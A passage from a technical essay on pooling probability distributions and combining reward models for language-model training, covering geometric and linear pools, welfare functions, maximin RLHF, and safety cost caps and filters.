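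The order of pooling and updating matters most when an action depends on a threshold. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, imagine a company board that is liable for an injury if its collective probability of causing one was high enough. If the order changes that probability, the verdict may be arbitrary. The same could happen with two safety critics that put the chance that an answer is harmful at 2% and 50%. Suppose they then receive evidence that is ten times as likely if the answer is harmful as if it is harmless. Averaging first and then updating gives 78%, while updating first and then averaging gives 54%, so a filter that blocks answers above 60% would block this one only if averaging came first. The geometric pool gives 59% either way. Dietrich and List add that when the order matters, anyone who controls when information comes out can manipulate the result.

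Elkin and Pettigrew are not convinced that the two orders should agree while the weights stay fixed. In their example, Daniel thinks a horse called Sugar probably won yesterday's race, and Fang thinks she probably lost. The newspaper reports that she won. Daniel now has the better record and arguably deserves more weight in a forecast of today's race.

Raiffa proved in 1968 that the two orders agree under linear pooling if one multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member gave to the evidence, then rescales the weights. In the cleaning-products example, the average likelihood is 0.37 under the helpfulness policy and 0.991 under the safety policy, so the weights should shift from 50% each to 27% and 73%. The careful answer then gets 0.500 in either order.

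I think this weakens the argument against linear pools considerably.

Reweighting the members of a linear pool in this way is equivalent to Bayesian updating on the assumption that exactly one of the models is right. The inconsistency arises only when a developer updates the models separately and then averages them with the old weights. A geometric pool doesn't need reweighting to stay consistent, but if its weights are fixed, it never gives more weight to the members that predicted the evidence better.

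### What else singles out the geometric pool

External Bayesianity alone doesn't single out the geometric pool. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) describes all the rules that satisfy it, including some geometric pools whose weights depend on what the members believe. Dietrich and List explain that two sets of opinions must get the same weights if shared evidence could turn one set into the other.

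Genest proved in 1984 that one further axiom is enough. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, call it the likelihood principle. It requires that, before rescaling, the pooled probability of each outcome be the same function of the members' probabilities for that outcome alone. This is a looser version of eventwise independence, and linear pools satisfy it too.

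The two axioms together force a product, roughly because of how updating changes the members' probabilities. Updating multiplies all the members' probabilities for an outcome by the same L, but divides each member's by a different rescaling constant. To keep those constants from affecting the result, h must turn separate rescalings of its inputs into one rescaling of its output, which products of powers do and sums don't. h must also pass the shared factor L through unchanged, so the powers must sum to one.

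Koliander and colleagues derive the geometric pool in a second way, letting h vary from outcome to outcome but requiring the pool to preserve unanimity. Dietrich and List consider the additional axioms technical and not compelling in their own right, so they think there is still no fully convincing characterisation of the geometric pool.

*Composite Bayesian inference* (Roche, 2019) emphasises a related property of the geometric pool that has a more obvious use. Ruling out some outcomes leaves the odds between the others unchanged. Suppose the developer adds a filter that blocks every full answer. The geometric pool then gives the careful answer a probability of 0.81, whether the filter applies to each policy or to the pool. The linear pool gives it 0.68 if the filter applies to each policy and 0.53 if it applies to the pool.

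### Shared and separate evidence

External Bayesianity applies to evidence that every member receives. If only one member receives it, the geometric pool dilutes it. With two equally weighted members, evidence that favors an outcome by ten to one then multiplies the pooled odds by only √10, or about three.

Individualwise Bayesianity rules out this dilution. It requires that updating one member on L and then pooling give the same result as pooling and then updating on L. Dietrich and List prove that multiplicative pools are the only rules that satisfy it.

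A multiplicative pool satisfies this condition because replacing p₁ with p₁L multiplies the whole product by L. To show that only multiplicative pools satisfy it, start with every member holding the uniform distribution, and call the resulting pool k. Updating a uniform distribution on a likelihood proportional to p₁ turns it into p₁, so replacing the first member's distribution with p₁ must turn the pool into k × p₁, rescaled. Doing the same for each of the other members gives k × p₁ × … × pₙ, again rescaled.

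No rule for two or more members can satisfy both axioms. If all n members learn the same evidence, individualwise Bayesianity requires multiplying the pool by Lⁿ, while external Bayesianity requires multiplying it by L. The table shows the effect for two members: updating first makes the full answer about ten times less likely than pooling first, because the multiplicative pool counts the evidence twice. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026), which proposes a product rule for two distributions, acknowledges that its rule is not externally Bayesian. Elkin and Pettigrew say that every multiplicative rule is externally Bayesian, but they consider only evidence that rules outcomes out completely, for which L is always 0 or 1 and Lⁿ therefore equals L.

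The choice between the two pools therefore depends on whether the members' evidence is shared or separate, as with the panel of climate experts. Dietrich (2008) points out in *Bayesian Group Belief* that separate evidence can also make the group's probability lower than any member's. If two members start at 90% on a hypothesis and separate evidence lowers each to 70%, their combined probability should be 38%.

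The general formula follows from Bayes' rule. If the members share a prior p, member i's opinion pᵢ is proportional to p × Lᵢ, so Lᵢ is proportional to pᵢ/p. When the pieces of evidence are independent, the group should start from p and multiply by every likelihood:

p × (p₁/p) × … × (pₙ/p) = p₁ × … × pₙ × p^(1−n).

Members don't have to disclose their evidence, because each member's shift from prior to opinion already contains its effect. The members' evidence has to be independent given which hypothesis is true. Dietrich notes that two jurors' evidence of guilt is normally correlated overall, because the defendant may be guilty.

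Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, also derive a product formula for conditionally independent experts. They derive a linear formula for a decision maker who specifies only the probabilities to expect from the experts on average and wants the results to meet a consistency condition. So Bayes' theorem can lead to either adding or multiplying, depending on what the decision maker knows about the experts.

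### Counting the starting point once

The factor p^(1−n) keeps a multiplicative pool from counting the shared starting point n times. Dietrich and List obtain it by requiring the pool to equal p when the members have learned nothing and so all still hold p.

Leaving the correction out can reverse a conclusion. Suppose that 20% of a model's programs are correct. A test suite passes 95% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, and a reviewer approves 80% of correct programs and 40% of wrong ones. A pass alone raises the probability that a program is correct from 20% to 54%, and an approval alone raises it to 33%. If the two checks make independent errors, a program that gets both is correct with probability 70%. Multiplying the two probabilities without the correction, then rescaling so that "correct" and "wrong" sum to 100%, gives only 37%, because it counts the initial 20% twice. The equal-weight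 linear and geometric pools both give about 44%, because they average the two estimates instead of accumulating the evidence.

For language models, the shared prior is the reference policy π₀. A policy trained on reward rᵢ is proportional to π₀ × exp(rᵢ/β), which has the form of a Bayesian update with exp(rᵢ/β) as the likelihood. Without the correction for the shared prior, a product of such policies favors answers that were already likely under π₀. It also tends to favor short answers, because an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which usually shrinks as the answer gets longer.

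Training once on the summed rewards avoids this problem because the single KL penalty brings in the reference policy, π₀, only once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this penalty as spread across the answer's tokens. The correction is needed when multiplying separately trained policies, each of which already contains π₀.

Members with different priors need a common prior. Dietrich and List suggest the geometric pool of the members' priors, arguing that these rest on shared background information. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) reaches the same choice through optimisation. It considers training with a separate KL penalty for each of several reference policies. A weighted sum of those penalties equals, up to a constant, a single KL penalty relative to the references' geometric pool.

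### Do several reward models carry separate evidence?

Averaging rewards gives the geometric pool, and summing them gives the corrected multiplicative pool. When the rewards are judgments about the same thing, the right choice depends on whether the models share evidence. Suppose that four reward models each score answer A above answer B by 2, and β is 1. Averaging multiplies the odds of A over B by e², about 7. Summing multiplies them by e⁸, about 3,000, which is appropriate only if each model has evidence that the others lack.

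Training the models on separate data is not enough to justify summing their scores. Models trained on separate samples of the same judges' comparisons should be averaged, like the two estimates of how often answers are harmful. A lead of 2 predicts that judges will pick A 88% of the time, but a summed lead of 8 would predict 99.97%. The test suite and the reviewer are a better case for summing.

Most real cases probably lie between full overlap and full independence. Koliander and colleagues propose a family of pools that covers the range:

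p₀^(1−W) × p₁^w₁ × … × pₙ^wₙ, where W = w₁ + … + wₙ.

Here p₀ is the shared starting distribution. Setting W to 1 gives the geometric pool, and setting every weight to 1 gives the corrected multiplicative pool. For trained policies, the formula becomes π₀ × exp((w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ)/β), so moving between the two pools only rescales the rewards.

Koliander and colleagues show that this family contains the correct rule when the models observe a quantity with Gaussian errors. In the simplest case, where all the errors have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the right total weight for n models is W = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Four models therefore count as 1.6 independent models if their correlation is 0.5, and as one if it is 1.

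Roche makes the same trade-off in choosing weights. Weights that sum to one assume as much redundancy as possible and tend to give cautious predictions, whereas setting every weight to one assumes independence and can give overconfident predictions. Roche recommends learning the weights from cases with known outcomes where possible. On a breast-cancer dataset, the learned weights had no clear relation to how well each feature distinguished the diagnoses by itself, because the fitting accounted for overlap between features. A developer could fit weights this way for several judges of correctness. Helpfulness and safety have no outcome to fit, so their weights have to come from the developer's priorities.

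### Products of experts

Machine-learning researchers multiply distributions for a different reason, which doesn't require the members to be forecasters. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, proposed building one complicated model by multiplying many simple ones, each enforcing a single constraint. For sentences, one expert could enforce tense agreement, another could enforce number agreement between subject and verb, and a third could favor placing size adjectives before color adjectives. Each expert can spread its probability over many bad sentences, as long as those sentences differ from expert to expert.

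Suppose there are ten yes-or-no requirements and 1,024 possible answers, one for each combination of requirements met and missed. Each expert covers a different requirement and splits 99% of its probability equally among the 512 answers that meet it. Each expert gives the one answer that meets all ten requirements a probability of only about 0.2%, and so does their linear pool. The full-strength product gives that answer 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

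The geometric pool gives the perfect answer a probability of only 0.7%, because a weight of one tenth reduces each expert's 99-to-1 preference to about 1.6 to 1. Hinton's argument therefore supports multiplying the experts with a weight of one each. A developer who averages ten rewards that enforce different requirements has to divide β by ten to get the same effect as that full product.

The experts still have to enforce different constraints, because the product counts a constraint twice if two experts enforce it. Hinton trained the experts together so that each could adjust to the others, and noted that separately trained experts must be raised to fractional powers before they are multiplied. In simulations, separate training also made the combined model more likely to get stuck in a poor solution. Reward models are usually trained separately, so Hinton's warning applies to them.

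Products are also harder to sample from than linear pools, which only require picking a member at random and sampling from it. For a product, Hinton describes having every expert generate an answer independently, repeating until all the answers match. This samples correctly but is typically very inefficient, so methods for combining models during text generation need approximations.

### Matching the pool to a scoring rule

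Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, connect the choice of pool to the choice of scoring rule. A scoring rule determines a forecaster's reward from the stated probabilities and the outcome, and it is proper if honest reporting maximises the expected reward. The quadratic rule is the Brier score turned into a reward. Under the logarithmic rule, the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

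Neyman and Roughgarden's quasi-arithmetic pooling combines forecasts according to the rule used to score them. For an event that either happens or doesn't, each forecast has a difference, defined as its score if the event happens minus its score if it doesn't. The pooled forecast is the one whose difference equals the weighted average of the members' differences. Under the quadratic rule, a forecast of p has a difference of 4p − 2, so averaging the differences averages the probabilities and gives the linear pool. Under the logarithmic rule, the difference is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and averaging log-odds gives the geometric pool.

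They prove that the matching pool maximises a forecaster's worst-case margin over the experts' weighted average score. This margin is the same for every outcome. In their example, three weather models put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. The geometric pool gives 31%, and under the logarithmic rule it beats the models' average score by 0.17 whether or not the hurricane hits. The linear pool gives 35%, which beats the average by 0.30 if the hurricane hits but by only 0.10 if it misses.

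The accuracy argument for the linear pool still holds, because it measures error from a different point of view. The geometric pool is the distribution q that minimises the weighted average of KL(q ‖ pᵢ). If q were the truth, the members would be less wrong on average than under any other candidate. The linear pool minimises the weighted average of KL(pᵢ ‖ q), which measures how wrong each member expects the pool to be. So even someone who uses the logarithmic rule should choose the linear pool if they judge it by the members' expectations. The penalty in reward training has the form KL(q ‖ pᵢ), with the trained policy as q, which is why averaging rewards leads to the geometric pool.

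*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes a one-to-one match between proper scoring rules and these pooling methods, so choosing a pool also implies a view about which errors matter. Neyman and Roughgarden point out that the quadratic rule treats probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 as nearly the same, while the logarithmic rule treats them as quite different. When safety critics screen millions of answers, the difference between a 0.01 and a 0.001 probability of harm is large, which is a reason to average the critics' log-odds, provided that their very small probabilities are reliable.

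## The case for protecting the worst-served objective

Whether a developer averages rewards or multiplies the trained policies, a large enough gain in helpfulness can outweigh any finite loss of safety. This seems wrong for some losses. Better recipes for a thousand users don't obviously make up for giving one user working instructions for a poison, and a model that pleases most people may still be unacceptable if it fails a minority. A developer who agrees can give low scores extra influence, train for whichever group is worst off, cap the expected harm, or block unsafe answers.

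### Power means

Suppose each objective has a positive utility uᵢ and a weight wᵢ, and the weights sum to one. The power mean with exponent p is

M(p) = (w₁u₁^p + … + wₙuₙ^p)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the weighted average. Lowering p gives low utilities more influence, and as p goes to minus infinity the power mean approaches the minimum. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but its limit there is the weighted product u₁^w₁ × … × uₙ^wₙ. For p near 0, u^p is about 1 + p log u, so the sum in brackets is about 1 + p(w₁ log u₁ + … + wₙ log uₙ). As p goes to 0, raising this to the power 1/p gives the exponential of the weighted average of the logarithms, which equals the weighted product.

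In economics, a welfare function is a rule that combines several people's utilities into one number. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) credits Cousins with a set of axioms that only the weighted power means satisfy, and *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) develops the theory. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) was an early application of welfare functions to language models. It used a reward model to predict how much a person with a given opinion would agree with a statement, then combined the predictions for a group by taking their average, product or minimum.

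Take two answers. X has a helpfulness utility of 0.9 and a safety utility of 0.1, and Y has 0.5 and 0.4. With equal weights:

| Exponent | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0 (product) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| −1 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| −∞ (minimum) | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The exponent sets the rate of exchange between the objectives. For answer X, a tiny gain in safety counts as much as an equal gain in helpfulness under the average, 9 times as much under the product, and 81 times as much at p = −1. Only the minimum allows no exchange at all. The product comes close if the utilities have a ceiling. For example, when safety is 0.01 and helpfulness can't exceed 1, the equal-weight product can't exceed 0.1.

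*GTAlign* (2025) compared four rewards in training: a score for the user's welfare, a score for the model's welfare, a linear combination of the two, and a weighted product. The product gave the highest social welfare, with an average improvement of 7.2%. It was also ahead on Pareto dominance in most of the settings. That comparison is more informative, because a welfare score can favor whichever formula it resembles.

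A developer also has to decide whether to apply the formula to each answer or to a policy's average scores. Of the three earlier answers, with scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), the third has the highest product and the highest minimum. With average scores, an even coin flip between the first two beats it on both measures, because the flip averages (0.5, 0.5). Each answer the policy gives would then score 0 on one objective.

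### The Nash product and geometric rationality

The product has a long history in bargaining theory. In 1950 John Nash considered two parties who will get utilities d₁ and d₂ if they fail to agree. From a few axioms, Nash derived that they should choose the outcome with the largest

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

among those that leave neither party worse off than no deal. The utilities are expected utilities, so the parties can agree on a lottery. Doubling one party's utilities doubles every product and leaves the choice unchanged, which means that the parties don't need a common unit. They do need the fallback point.

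For reward models, the fallback could be the reference policy's average reward under each model. Subtracting these averages cancels the arbitrary constants that Bradley–Terry data don't determine. The product of the differences then favors policies that beat the reference policy on every objective.

Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a similar rule, called geometric rationality, for a single agent with several goals. The agent calculates each goal's expected utility, then takes the weighted geometric average across goals. One attraction is that multiplying a goal's utilities by a billion doesn't change the agent's choice, so a goal can't dominate just by having enormous stakes. Another is that a goal that already does very well in some situations has to give way in others.

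Giving way in this sense conflicts with the independence axiom of expected utility, which requires that mixing the same extra possibility into two options never reverses their order. Suppose plan P gives two groups of users utilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and plan Q gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The products are 0.27 and 0.24, so P ranks higher. Now suppose the chosen plan takes effect only if a coin lands heads, and on tails the first group gets 1 and the second gets 0 whichever plan is chosen. P then gives expected utilities of 0.95 and 0.15, with a product of 0.14, and Q gives 0.70 and 0.30, with a product of 0.21. Q now ranks higher because the first group is already well off on tails.

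Critics of such preferences point out that once the coin has landed heads, a developer who recalculates will prefer P and might pay to abandon the plan. Defenders reply that an agent can keep to its plan, still counting the tails case even though it didn't happen. That is coherent, but it is awkward for training, because the right answer to one prompt then depends on how well each group fares on all the other prompts.

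Another objection comes from a commenter on the online essay *Should we maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility?*, who argues that utility is by definition the quantity whose ordinary expectation a consistent agent maximises, so averaging it geometrically makes no sense. Someone writing down values for a robot to act on would choose different numbers depending on how the robot averaged them. The essay's author replies that "utility" can also mean how good an outcome is, and that ordinary averaging can't express some preferences, such as Garrabrant's preference for certain lotteries over any definite outcome. The commenter's point holds for rules that rank definite answers, where taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, but it doesn't refute Garrabrant's rule, which multiplies expectations.

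Multiplying utilities also requires a meaningful zero point and no negative values. Another commenter suggests that geometric averages suit wealth, which has a natural zero, and that arithmetic averages suit welfare, which can get worse without limit. A safety critic that outputs a probability of harm has a natural zero, unlike a Bradley–Terry reward.

Harwood's online essay *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics* considers another rule, which takes the geometric average over the possible outcomes of one gamble. Suppose a repeated bet raises your wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%, with equal chances. Average wealth grows by 5% a round, but a typical gambler's wealth shrinks by about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. A gambler following the rule would decline the bet. The rule is equivalent to maximising the expected logarithm of utility, so it satisfies independence as long as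 every utility is positive. But any chance of a zero-utility outcome, however small, makes the whole average zero. Language models give at least a tiny probability to almost every string of text, so if a harmful answer has zero utility, all policies tie at zero. The essay suggests comparing the probabilities of a zero outcome first and averaging the rest only to break ties, which amounts to giving safety strict priority.

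Averaging utilities geometrically differs from pooling probabilities geometrically, which amounts to averaging rewards. If we treat the utilities of X and Y as rewards, the geometric pool of the two trained policies favors X, which has the higher average, while the Nash product favors Y. Zero also means something different in each case. A policy gives an answer zero probability only if the reward is minus infinity or the reference policy never gives that answer, whereas a utility of zero is just the bottom of a chosen scale. So an argument for one operation does not support the other. External Bayesianity, for example, concerns evidence and has no bearing on fairness between objectives.

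### Maximin training across groups of users

The philosopher John Rawls argued for judging a society by the position of its worst-off members. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the idea to groups of users with different preferences. Their objective is to find the policy π that maximises

min over groups g of (expected reward r_g) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The method assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each reward model on its own annotators' data, and repeats both steps, so the developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. Then, at every step of policy training, it updates the policy toward the reward of the group with the lowest current score.

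In the main experiment, GPT-4 played annotators with contrasting preferences, and the policy was Tulu2-7B, an open model. Each of three datasets had 60 training annotators from two groups, and the method had sorted all of them correctly after four rounds. For comparison, Chakraborty and colleagues trained single reward models on data in which group A outnumbered group B by various ratios. In a test on one dataset, a single reward model trained at a ratio of 10 to 1 predicted 71.6% of group A's choices but only 42% of group B's, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 then compared each trained policy with the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. The percentages of wins were:

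| Training | Data 1, A | Data 1, B | Data 2, A | Data 2, B | Data 3, A | Data 3, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Single reward, 1 to 1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

Maximin raised group B's result by 10 to 15 points over the 10-to-1 baseline without lowering group A's. Group B's gain over the balanced baseline was only 2 to 8 points, which could easily be noise with 50 prompts. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from no longer weighting the groups by their number of annotators. An equal-weight average of the two groups' rewards would also remove that weighting, but it wasn't among the baselines, which were all single reward models. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), which uses controlled preference data,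 likewise attributes the poor treatment of minorities to averaging during reward learning.

Maximin is closely related to a weighted sum. The lowest of several scores equals their smallest possible weighted average, because that average puts all its weight on the lowest score. *MPO* (2025) uses this fact to connect maximin training to ordinary weighted rewards. The objective is concave in the policy and linear in the weights, so one can also choose the weights first. The maximin policy is then the optimal policy for some fixed weighted average of the groups' rewards, and therefore a geometric pool of the groups' own policies. Maximin adds a way to find those weights, by shifting them toward whichever group is worst served.

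*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) shows that maximin, which puts all the weight on the worst-off group, does badly when that group is also small, because the group's reward model has little data to learn from. The paper's method lets the groups' reward models share a layer trained on everyone's data. In a film review task with a 1% minority, this raised the minority's average score from 0.590 to 0.687, compared with 0.808 for a policy trained on the true rewards. On school mathematics problems, the shared layer also helped when the minority made up 10% of annotators or less. The original maximin method did better with larger minorities, scoring 0.317 against 0.277 at 15% and 0.296 against 0.270 at 20%.

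*APPA* (2026) objects that maximizing only the lowest group's reward ignores the other groups' rewards at each step and can stall once the worst group improves. Its method gives every group some weight, with more for groups that have done poorly so far, and returns to a plain average once the groups' rewards are nearly equal. None of this is standard practice yet. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that some of the proposed links between such methods and social choice theory appear only in preprints.

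### Capping expected harm

Helpfulness and safety don't have equal standing in the way that two groups of users do. Most developers want as much helpfulness as they can get once a model is safe enough. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, express this as a constraint:

maximise expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to expected cost ≤ τ.

The cost comes from a safety critic, and τ is the cap. Dai and colleagues trained the critic on comparisons of harmfulness and on labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe. The labels set the zero point of the cost scale, which comparisons alone don't determine, so a positive cost means "unsafe".

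Training enforces the cap by subtracting λ × (expected cost − τ) from the objective, where λ is a multiplier that can't be negative. It alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ, which rises while the expected cost is above the cap and falls while it is below. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this formulation as a standard test case.

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B, an early open model. According to human labels, harmful answers to their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model more helpful than the original by 364 Elo points and more harmless by 238. The combining rule doesn't account for all of the improvement, because each round also added new preference data and, from the second round on, prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

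At any fixed λ, the capped problem is an ordinary weighted sum. The term λτ is a constant, so the policy maximises the expected value of r − λc minus the KL penalty. By the formula for the optimal policy, the solution is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β).

A weighted sum can therefore reach every policy that a cap on harm can. With a cap, the developer specifies an acceptable amount of harm instead of a rate of exchange between helpfulness and harm.

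In the cleaning-products example, the helpfulness policy gives a probability of 0.70 to the full answer, 0.29 to the careful answer and 0.01 to the refusal. Suppose β is 1, and the full answer has a cost of 1 and the others 0. The expected cost is then the probability of a full answer. Capping that probability at 5% requires a λ of about 3.8 and changes the three probabilities to 0.05, 0.92 and 0.03. Capping it at 0.5% requires a λ of about 6.1. Few developers could have guessed these values of λ in advance, but many could say whether a 5% chance of a full answer is acceptable.

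*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* finds the multiplier λ without retraining the model. Expected cost never rises as λ increases (its slope is minus the variance of the cost, divided by β), so a binary search on a small set of prompts can find the right value. When the model generated several answers and kept the one with the highest r − λc, multipliers smaller than the calibrated one let the cost exceed the cap, and larger ones reduced helpfulness more than the cap required.

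Dai and colleagues' adaptive multiplier beat all seven fixed weights they tried, from 0.01 to 100, which is odd if a fixed weight can do the same job. Weights of 5 or more sacrificed too much helpfulness, weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed too much safety, and 1 and 2 still did worse than the adaptive method. The best weight may have been between those tested. A changing multiplier may also help in a real training run, which stops short of the theoretical optimum. Adaptive multipliers have their own problems, because the policy and the multiplier keep reacting to each other. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) is about guaranteeing that the final policy, rather than an average over training, is close to the best one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead.

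### A cap on the average or a filter on every answer

Dai and colleagues first required every answer to have a cost of zero or less. They replaced this with a cap on the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible answer. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that a cap on the average can allow unsafe answers. If a model answers two prompts with costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, which meets the cap of zero, but the second answer is unsafe.

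They fix this by replacing each cost c with max(c, 0), so that making a safe answer even safer does not lower the average. The average of these rectified costs is zero only if the model never gives an unsafe answer. In one experiment, they started from a model whose average cost was already below the cap, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with the ordinary cap made it no safer, while training with rectified costs reduced the number of unsafe answers. With a fixed multiplier, the objective is again a weighted sum, now of r and −max(c, 0).

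*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses rare but severe harms, which barely change an average. Ideally, the trained policy's harmfulness scores would be no higher than the reference policy's at any percentile. The resulting models were more harmless than ones trained with Safe RLHF, including on a separate set of harmful requests, and remained competitive on helpfulness. However, the constraint used in training adds up the improvements across percentiles and ignores any deterioration, so a policy could in principle satisfy it by making mild answers milder while its worst answers got worse. Giving more weight to the highest percentiles reduces this risk.

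A hard filter sets the probability of every unsafe answer to zero and rescales the rest:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) if c(y) ≤ 0, and π(y) = 0 otherwise.

In the cleaning-products example, filtering out the full answer leaves the careful answer with a probability of 0.97 and the refusal with 0.03. No finite multiplier λ achieves the same result, because each tenfold reduction in the full answer's probability requires raising λ by about 2.3, so reaching zero would take an infinite penalty. For the same reason, giving unsafe answers a reward of zero in training makes them rarer without excluding them, as does the gentler practice of counting a secondary reward only when a primary one is high enough.

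SafeDPO, another training method, prioritizes safety by changing the comparison data. *Suan* (2026) explains that SafeDPO swaps the two answers if judges preferred an unsafe one to a safe one, and discards the pair if both are unsafe. An unsafe answer then can't win a comparison with a safe one, however helpful it is. *BSO* (2026) points out that SafeDPO also adds a safety margin to such comparisons, a heuristic that doesn't follow from the constrained objective. The resulting model can still give unsafe answers, so a developer who wants a guarantee also needs a filter.

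Filters treat a cost score just above zero as forbidden and one just below it as harmless. That makes sense for instructions that could kill many people, but less sense for medical advice, where a slightly risky answer may be much more useful than a perfectly safe one. A cap or a weighted sum can take that difference into account.

### Impossible caps, arbitrary units and mistaken critics

The link between caps and weighted sums depends on Slater's condition, which requires that some policy have an expected cost strictly below the cap. If every policy exceeds the cap, the multiplier rises without limit and helpfulness soon stops mattering. A cap on harm alone can usually be met, because the model can refuse. If there is a second cap, for instance on refusals, the model may be able to meet either one but not both. Peng and colleagues' rectified costs never satisfy Slater's condition, because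 their average can't fall below zero. Exact compliance may then require an infinite multiplier, and in practice the developer has to decide how much violation to tolerate.

The minimum depends on the units of the scores and their arbitrary constants. If one group's reward model gives scores 5 points higher than another's, maximin may train only for the second group, however badly the first is doing. Measuring each group's gain over the reference policy removes the constant but leaves the unit, which in a Bradley–Terry model reflects how consistently the judges choose. A group whose members agree strongly gets larger reward differences than a divided group with equally important interests. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) lists which rules standard axioms of social choice permit, depending on what can be compared between people. The rule has to be a sum if only units are comparable,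 and the minimum or the maximum if only levels are. The power means in general require meaningful ratios.

Every rule that protects safety also relies on the safety critic. In Dai and colleagues' third round, the critic classified 85.9% of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe. Suppose a filter misclassifies 14% of safe answers and 14% of harmful ones, and screens 1,000 answers, of which 20 are harmful. It will let about 3 harmful answers through and block about 137 safe ones, so nearly nine in ten blocked answers will be safe. Taking the minimum over several critics for the same objective is one defense against such errors, but it doesn't prevent an objective from being neglected.

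It is also uncertain whether a lower measured cost means less harm. In the tests of calibrated multipliers, scores from dedicated reward and cost models differed greatly between no safety penalty, the calibrated one and an excessive one, but ratings from GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, barely differed. Its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the dedicated models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* concludes that GPT-4o-mini was merging the two into a general impression of quality. That is plausible, but it could also be that some of the reduction in cost was detectable only by models trained to measure it.

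## Which requirements cannot all be met

A linear pool gives the same result whether a developer merges outcomes before or after pooling, and a geometric pool gives the same result whether the developer updates on shared evidence before or after pooling. With more than two possible worlds, the only rule that has both properties and preserves unanimity is a dictatorship, which copies one model and ignores the rest. Similar impossibility theorems cover rankings, judgments of independence, and groups whose members differ in both beliefs and values.

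### Merging outcomes and updating on evidence

Christian Genest proved in 1984 that only a dictatorship satisfies eventwise independence, unanimity preservation and external Bayesianity together (recounted in Pennock and Wellman, 2013, *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*).

The first two axioms leave only linear pools, so it is enough to see why those fail the third. Take two members with weights w₁ and w₂. Let m₁ and m₂ be the average likelihood of the evidence under each member's distribution, and let p₁′ and p₂′ be the distributions after updating. Pooling first and updating first then differ by

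w₁w₂ × (m₁ − m₂) / (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂) × (p₁′ − p₂′).

The difference is zero if the members gave the evidence the same probability, or if they agree after seeing it. But a rule has to work in every case, and that happens only if one of the weights is zero.

With just two possible worlds, the geometric pool satisfies all three axioms. A developer whose safety critics each output a single probability of harm can therefore average their log-odds without violating any of the axioms. This is no longer true when the critics distinguish kinds of harm. If they disagree about which kind is likely, listing the kinds separately lowers the total probability of harm in the geometric pool, as happened with the two wordings of "yes" in the paraphrase example. A developer who uses a geometric pool should therefore fix the list of categories in advance and choose it on its merits.

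Weakening the axioms doesn't help much. Koliander and colleagues prove that, for continuous quantities, external Bayesianity still leads to dictatorship without unanimity and even when the function that pools an event's probabilities can differ between events. A dictatorship satisfies ten of the twelve axioms they study, and they remark that satisfying many axioms doesn't make a rule useful.

Raiffa's reweighted linear pool is a better way around the theorem, which covers only rules that depend solely on the members' current distributions. The pool also uses a record of how probable each member found the earlier evidence. This lets it treat merged outcomes and new evidence consistently, but the developer has to keep that record.

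Pennock and Wellman prove a related result about pooling a distribution piece by piece. In a version of their example, two models describe answers by length and then by helpfulness given length. Under model 1, 20% of answers are long, and 40% of the long ones and 60% of the short ones are helpful. Under model 2, 80% are long, and 80% of the long ones and 30% of the short ones are helpful. Averaging piece by piece gives a 50% chance that an answer is long and a 60% chance that a long answer is helpful, so 30% of answers are both long and helpful. If the models instead describe the same distributions by helpfulness and then by length given helpfulness, averaging piece by piece gives 33%. Averaging the complete distributions gives 36%.

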